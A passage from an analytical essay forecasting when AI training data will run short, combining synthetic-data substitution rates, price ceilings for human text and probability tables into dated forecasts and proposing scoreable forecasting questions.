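2. *State which methods the date assumes.* Hubbert's curve was a good forecast for oil drilling without shale. A date for text should likewise say how much the filters keep and how many passes are worthwhile, so that others can update it when either changes. This rule is also safe, because following it costs nothing.

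3. *Don't project rapid growth in demand for long.* Ten doublings multiply demand by about a thousand, as Hubbert pointed out, and no finite resource can support many rounds of that. The rule is reliable about the direction. It can't tell a forecaster when growth will slow, so recent evidence on training sets should count for more than any historical average.

4. *Expect the stock estimate to rise, within limits.* If developers learned to use all of the indexed web, full use would come two and a half to four years later at recent growth rates. That is an upper limit for better filtering, and a forecaster should normally add much less. Estimates can also shrink. Hubbert reported that the figure for the world's coal had fallen from 6,000 to 2,500 billion tonnes, after geologists excluded beds that were hard to mine and allowed for losses. A court ruling against training on web text could do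 the same to the stock of text.

5. *Widen the published interval, mostly at the late end.* The 2024 median lay more than two years beyond the 2022 intervals. Doubling the distance from the 2024 median to the end of its interval would move that end from 2032 to 2036. The case for widening is strong, but the factor of two is a guess, since it rests on a single revision.

6. *Don't extend this optimism to new writing.* Public questions and answers are more like cod or old forests than like oil, because they depend on regrowth and nobody is paid to protect them. The analogy is loose, but a large archive like Stack Overflow's can hide a loss of new posts for years, much as good catches hid the decline of the cod.

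## Combine the estimates into one forecast

As with coal and cryolite, forecasters have to predict separately when training sets will grow as large as the stock of human text, whether text will become expensive, and whether AI progress will slow. The last two depend mostly on how cheaply developers can replace human text.

### When a developer stops buying human text

A developer should stop adding human text when

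h > s/k

Here k is the substitution rate, h is the full price of a human token and s is the full price of a substitute token, with both prices including the computing to train on the token. (In the earlier formulas for synthetic data, the letters s and k stood for other quantities.)

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating a million synthetic tokens costs about 20 cents and training on them costs about 80 cents, so s is $1. If k is 0.2, five synthetic tokens replace one human token, so the developer should pay at most $5 per million human tokens, including training. Training costs 80 cents, which leaves at most $4.20 for the text.

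The rate k falls as the developer uses more of the substitute, because the thirtieth rewrite of a page adds less than the first. The simplest way to allow for this is

k = k₀(1 − x)

where x is the substitute's share of the training text and k₀ is the rate at the start. The straight line is an assumption, but experiments give some idea of k₀. Kim and colleagues' average rate of 0.026 implies a k₀ of about 0.05 if the rate fell steadily to almost nothing over their 32 rewrites. Yu and Xiong's 0.7, measured on tests, is a reasonable upper value. The table gives the most a developer should pay for a million human tokens, on top of the $8 it costs to train a model with a trillion active parameters on them.

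| Starting rate k₀ | No synthetic text yet | Half synthetic | 90% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $3.70 | $15 | $110 |
| 0.2 | $33 | $74 | $400 |
| 0.05 | $155 | $320 | $1,600 |

Suppose a developer has used all the cheap web text and is considering scanning novels at $110 per million tokens. If k₀ is 0.7, it should wait to scan them until 90% of its training text is synthetic. If k₀ is 0.2, it should start scanning when about 65% is synthetic, and if k₀ is 0.05, it should scan the novels before writing any synthetic text.

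Developers pay far more than these ceilings for some human data, because k can be zero for a particular fact or skill. The models in *It's All Training* learned only from synthetic text and got the best factual accuracy scores for their sizes, using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than their competitors. But when asked about people and things missing from the source texts, one of them declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a web-trained model. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but rewriting the source texts can't supply the missing facts. When k is zero, s/k no longer limits the price, and the developer will pay whatever the knowledge is worth to it.

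One recent training mixture suggests that shortages already differ by subject. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones. On average, they used their code 2.3 times, their science and mathematics text 2.1 times, and their English web text 1.5 times. They also left out some of their multilingual web text, so they were probably not short of text in general.

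### Three kinds of data

#### General web text

Repetition and rephrasing are the substitutes here, so the table of ceilings applies directly. Web text costs a few cents per million tokens, well below every ceiling, so under the rule a developer always uses good free text. The rule only limits what the developer will pay for more. The evidence on k₀ is limited, and the forecast below assigns probabilities of 30% to a value of 0.7, 45% to 0.2 and 25% to 0.05.

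#### Expert knowledge that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a developer can pay an expert to write out a solution or let a model try until a checker accepts its answer. At the rates used earlier, an expert's 1,000-word solution costs $100 and a model's attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. The switching rule then gives the lowest k at which the model's solutions are the better buy:

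| Model's success rate | Cost of one correct solution | Lowest k that favours the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7.50 | 0.075 |
| 2% | $75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5% | $300 | 3 |

If a model's checked solution is about as useful for training as an expert's, developers should stop buying written solutions to problems that their models solve more than about 1.5% of the time. They still need experts to solve harder problems and to write the tasks. Forethought, a research organisation, points out in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so experts can make training data that is better than their own work. But it expects data quality to become harder to improve once models surpass the experts, so good tasks should keep getting more expensive.

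#### Practical knowledge that nobody has recorded

A technician may know from the sound of a turbine that a bearing is about to fail. There is no written text about that turbine to rephrase, and no program can score the technician's judgment, so k is close to zero and the forecast depends on the cost of making recordings.

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. At an assumed rate of $10 an hour in extra pay, 700 hours of recording per person would cost $7 million per occupation, or $7 billion for a thousand occupations. Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a single quarter.

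Money is therefore not the main obstacle. Forethought's timetable assumes an AI that learns as much from an hour of experience as a person does, but current models learn less. Employers may also refuse to share the recordings. Forethought expects many of them to agree if the resulting model works only for them, but a hundred competitors would then each pay for their own recordings of the same job. Processing can partly make up for a shortage of recordings. Lorica describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots.

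### Put probabilities on the date of full use

Three numbers determine when training sets reach the stock of general text. None of them is a direct measurement.

| Input | Values and probabilities | Basis | Years to full use, other inputs at their middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective stock, in tokens | 100 trillion (15%), 300 trillion (60%), 1,000 trillion (25%) | Published estimate; assumed weights, tilted upwards because such estimates usually rise | 0.5, 2.8, 5.4 |
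| Largest training set today | 40 trillion (45%), 80 trillion (40%), 150 trillion (15%) | Inferred from disclosures and computing | 4.3, 2.8, 1.5 |
| Yearly growth from now on | 1.3-fold (25%), 1.6-fold (50%), 2-fold (25%) | Assumed, a little below the recent average | 5.0, 2.8, 1.9 |

Disclosures from 2026 favour the smaller training sets. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*. Raschka reports that Thinking Machines used 45 trillion for Inkling, but these included images, audio and video. Inkling's total is only three times that of Llama 3, which came out 27 months earlier, so the largest disclosed training sets have grown about 1.6-fold a year.

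The best evidence for a larger figure is in Epoch AI's table of models, which lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI probably inferred that number from its estimate of the computing used, because the model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and dividing the estimate by six times that parameter count gives roughly 150 trillion. If so, the figure includes any computing for reinforcement learning as if it were text. It still justifies giving 150 trillion a 15% chance.

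The three inputs have 27 combinations. A stock of 300 trillion, a training set of 40 trillion and growth of 1.6-fold have a joint probability of 60% × 45% × 50%, or 13.5%, and put full use 4.3 years away. Doing the same for the other 26 and adding up the probabilities gives:

- a 26% chance of full use by the end of 2028
- a 54% chance by the end of 2030
- an 81% chance by the end of 2032

The combined forecast has a median of mid-2030 and an 80% interval from the end of 2027 to the summer of 2034. Villalobos and colleagues' median was 2028, and slower growth in training sets explains most of the difference. The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but a large training set today would mean growth has been fast and may stay fast, so the true range is probably a bit wider.

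The stock now moves the date more than any other single input. Growth mattered most in the earlier result, but slower growth makes each extra token last longer. A tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by 2.6 years at 2.4-fold growth and by 4.9 years at 1.6-fold growth. But the two inputs about training sets together move the date by almost seven years, and developers could settle one of them now by publishing a number.

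### From full use to prices and progress

Suppose "text becomes expensive" means that at least two developers pay over $10 per million tokens for permission to train on old, ordinary web text. By the earlier formula, text is worth that much to a developer whose model is about three times too large for its data. If computing grows fourfold a year, that happens about nine months after full use. For text to become expensive by the end of 2030, three things have to go right for the owners:

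- Full use comes by March 2030 (48%).
- The starting rate k₀ is 0.2 or lower, so that synthetic text doesn't hold the price below $10 (70%).
- Owners manage to charge, although free copies of much of the web exist (an assumed one in three).

Multiplying these gives about 11%.

It is even less likely that a shortage of text will slow AI progress by at least a third by the end of 2030. Full use would have to come by about the end of 2028 (26%), because running out has little effect at first. Substitutes would also have to be poor, with a k₀ of 0.05 (25%), and better methods and reinforcement learning would have to fail to make up the difference (an assumed 50%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 3%. The last two are guesses, and doubling both raises the result to 13%.

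Forethought argues that in 2025 limited data was already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that reinforcement learning kept overall progress going at about the same pace. On this account, data can start to limit pretraining before overall progress slows, so the two need separate forecasts.

| Kind of data | Stock reached by end of 2030 | Expensive by end of 2030 | Progress slowed by end of 2030 |
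|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 54% | 11% | 3% |
| Expert knowledge that a program can check | No fixed stock | Good coding tasks already cost thousands of dollars | Unlikely while models solve some of the new tasks |
| Unrecorded practical knowledge | No stock until somebody records it | Likely | More likely than not, but only in the jobs concerned |

### Signs that should change the forecast

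The thresholds below are judgments, chosen so that ordinary noise is unlikely to reach them.

| Sign | Threshold | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training sets | A text set of 150 trillion tokens by the end of 2027, or good evidence that none exceeds 60 trillion | Move the central date to mid-2029 in the first case and to 2031 or 2032 in the second |
| Licence renewals | Training-only fees for old archives rise by over 10% a year for several unrelated owners, with no new court ruling | Raise the chance that text becomes expensive |
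| Data's share of developers' spending | Text alone reaches 10% of the cost of pretraining | Treat general text as scarce already |
| Synthetic share of training text | Above 50% in several leading models that still do well on obscure facts, or back below 30% | Raise k₀ in the first case and lower it in the second |
| Price of a decent coding task | Above $20,000, or below $1,000 | Above: expect slower gains from reinforcement learning. Below: models can probably write their own tasks |

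The 10% threshold for spending comes from the loss formula. If a developer paid the full marginal value for every token, text would account for (x − 1)/x of its pretraining bill, where x is now the data's share of the avoidable loss divided by the model's share. At that price, spending 10% of the bill on text would mean the model is about a third too large for its text. Developers get most of their text almost free, so a 10% share would indicate a worse shortage.

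No developer publishes this share. Depue's figure for all data suppliers is $7 billion a year, only part of it for text. Anthropic alone spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The synthetic share is just as hard to observe. In Tramel's online tracker of synthetic pretraining data, several columns for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are still marked "TBD".

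### Existing forecasts, and three questions to score

Forecasting sites have posted questions about data limits, but most are too vague to score. Manifold's *We are going to start running out of data*, a play-money market, asked what year a shortage would begin. At one point its few traders put 62% on the years up to 2026. The question never defines a shortage, and all bets are cancelled if none happens, so the 62% assumes that one will happen.

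A precise question can also fail if developers keep the answer secret. In Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models*, traders bet on whether, before 2026, a leading model used more computing after pretraining than during it. Its creator reopened the question in January 2026 because nobody could tell, and traders have since put the chance at 37%.

*Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved "yes" in March 2022, almost four years before its deadline. A separate question about dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, stood at only 15%. A forecast needs to define "tokens" as carefully as the type of model, since a training set can include repeats, pictures and synthetic text.

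Surveys are less useful. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that TechSpot reported, 76% thought that adding more computing and data to current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Respondents could hold that view whether or not text is running out. The closest expert judgment is from 2023, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling, as Villalobos and colleagues note. Their team's own 20% estimate covers the period to 2040. The inputs above make full use almost certain by then, and the same multiplication gives a 12% chance of a slowdown.

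Three better questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2028, would be:

1. Will a developer report that it pretrained one language model on at least 100 trillion tokens of text, counting repeats but not images, audio or video? (35%. The inputs imply an 89% chance that such a training set will exist, but its owner may not say so.)
2. Will a developer report that models wrote or rewrote over half of the pretraining tokens for a model with at least 20 billion parameters? (60%. Manifold's *By 2025 will there be a competitive large language model* asked something similar and stood at 75%, but left room for argument over which models count as competitive.)
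3. Will news reports or company filings show two developers paying over $10 per million tokens for non-exclusive permission to train on web pages or forum posts from before November 2022, with no right to display them? (Under 5%.)

All three should resolve "no" if nobody publishes the figures. Otherwise secrecy would leave them open indefinitely.

### Common mistakes

An old mistake is to treat the stock of data as fixed. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo relayed a warning from Stanford's AI Index that high-quality language data would probably run out in 2024. Better filtering had already made that estimate of the stock obsolete.

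Forecasters can also easily count a substitute twice. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes a threefold gain from repetition, so multiplying by three again gives 900 trillion and a date more than two years too late. Forecasters make the same mistake with synthetic text if they subtract it from the size of training sets and then add it to the stock.

Comparing unlike quantities has a similar effect. Beam's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens are about 14% of the 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the indexed web. Dividing by the effective stock instead gives less than 5%, which makes the remaining supply look three times larger than it is.

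The most tempting mistake is to treat a legal settlement as a scarcity price. Anthropic paid authors about $30,000 per million tokens in a settlement, almost 20 times the highest ceiling in the first table.
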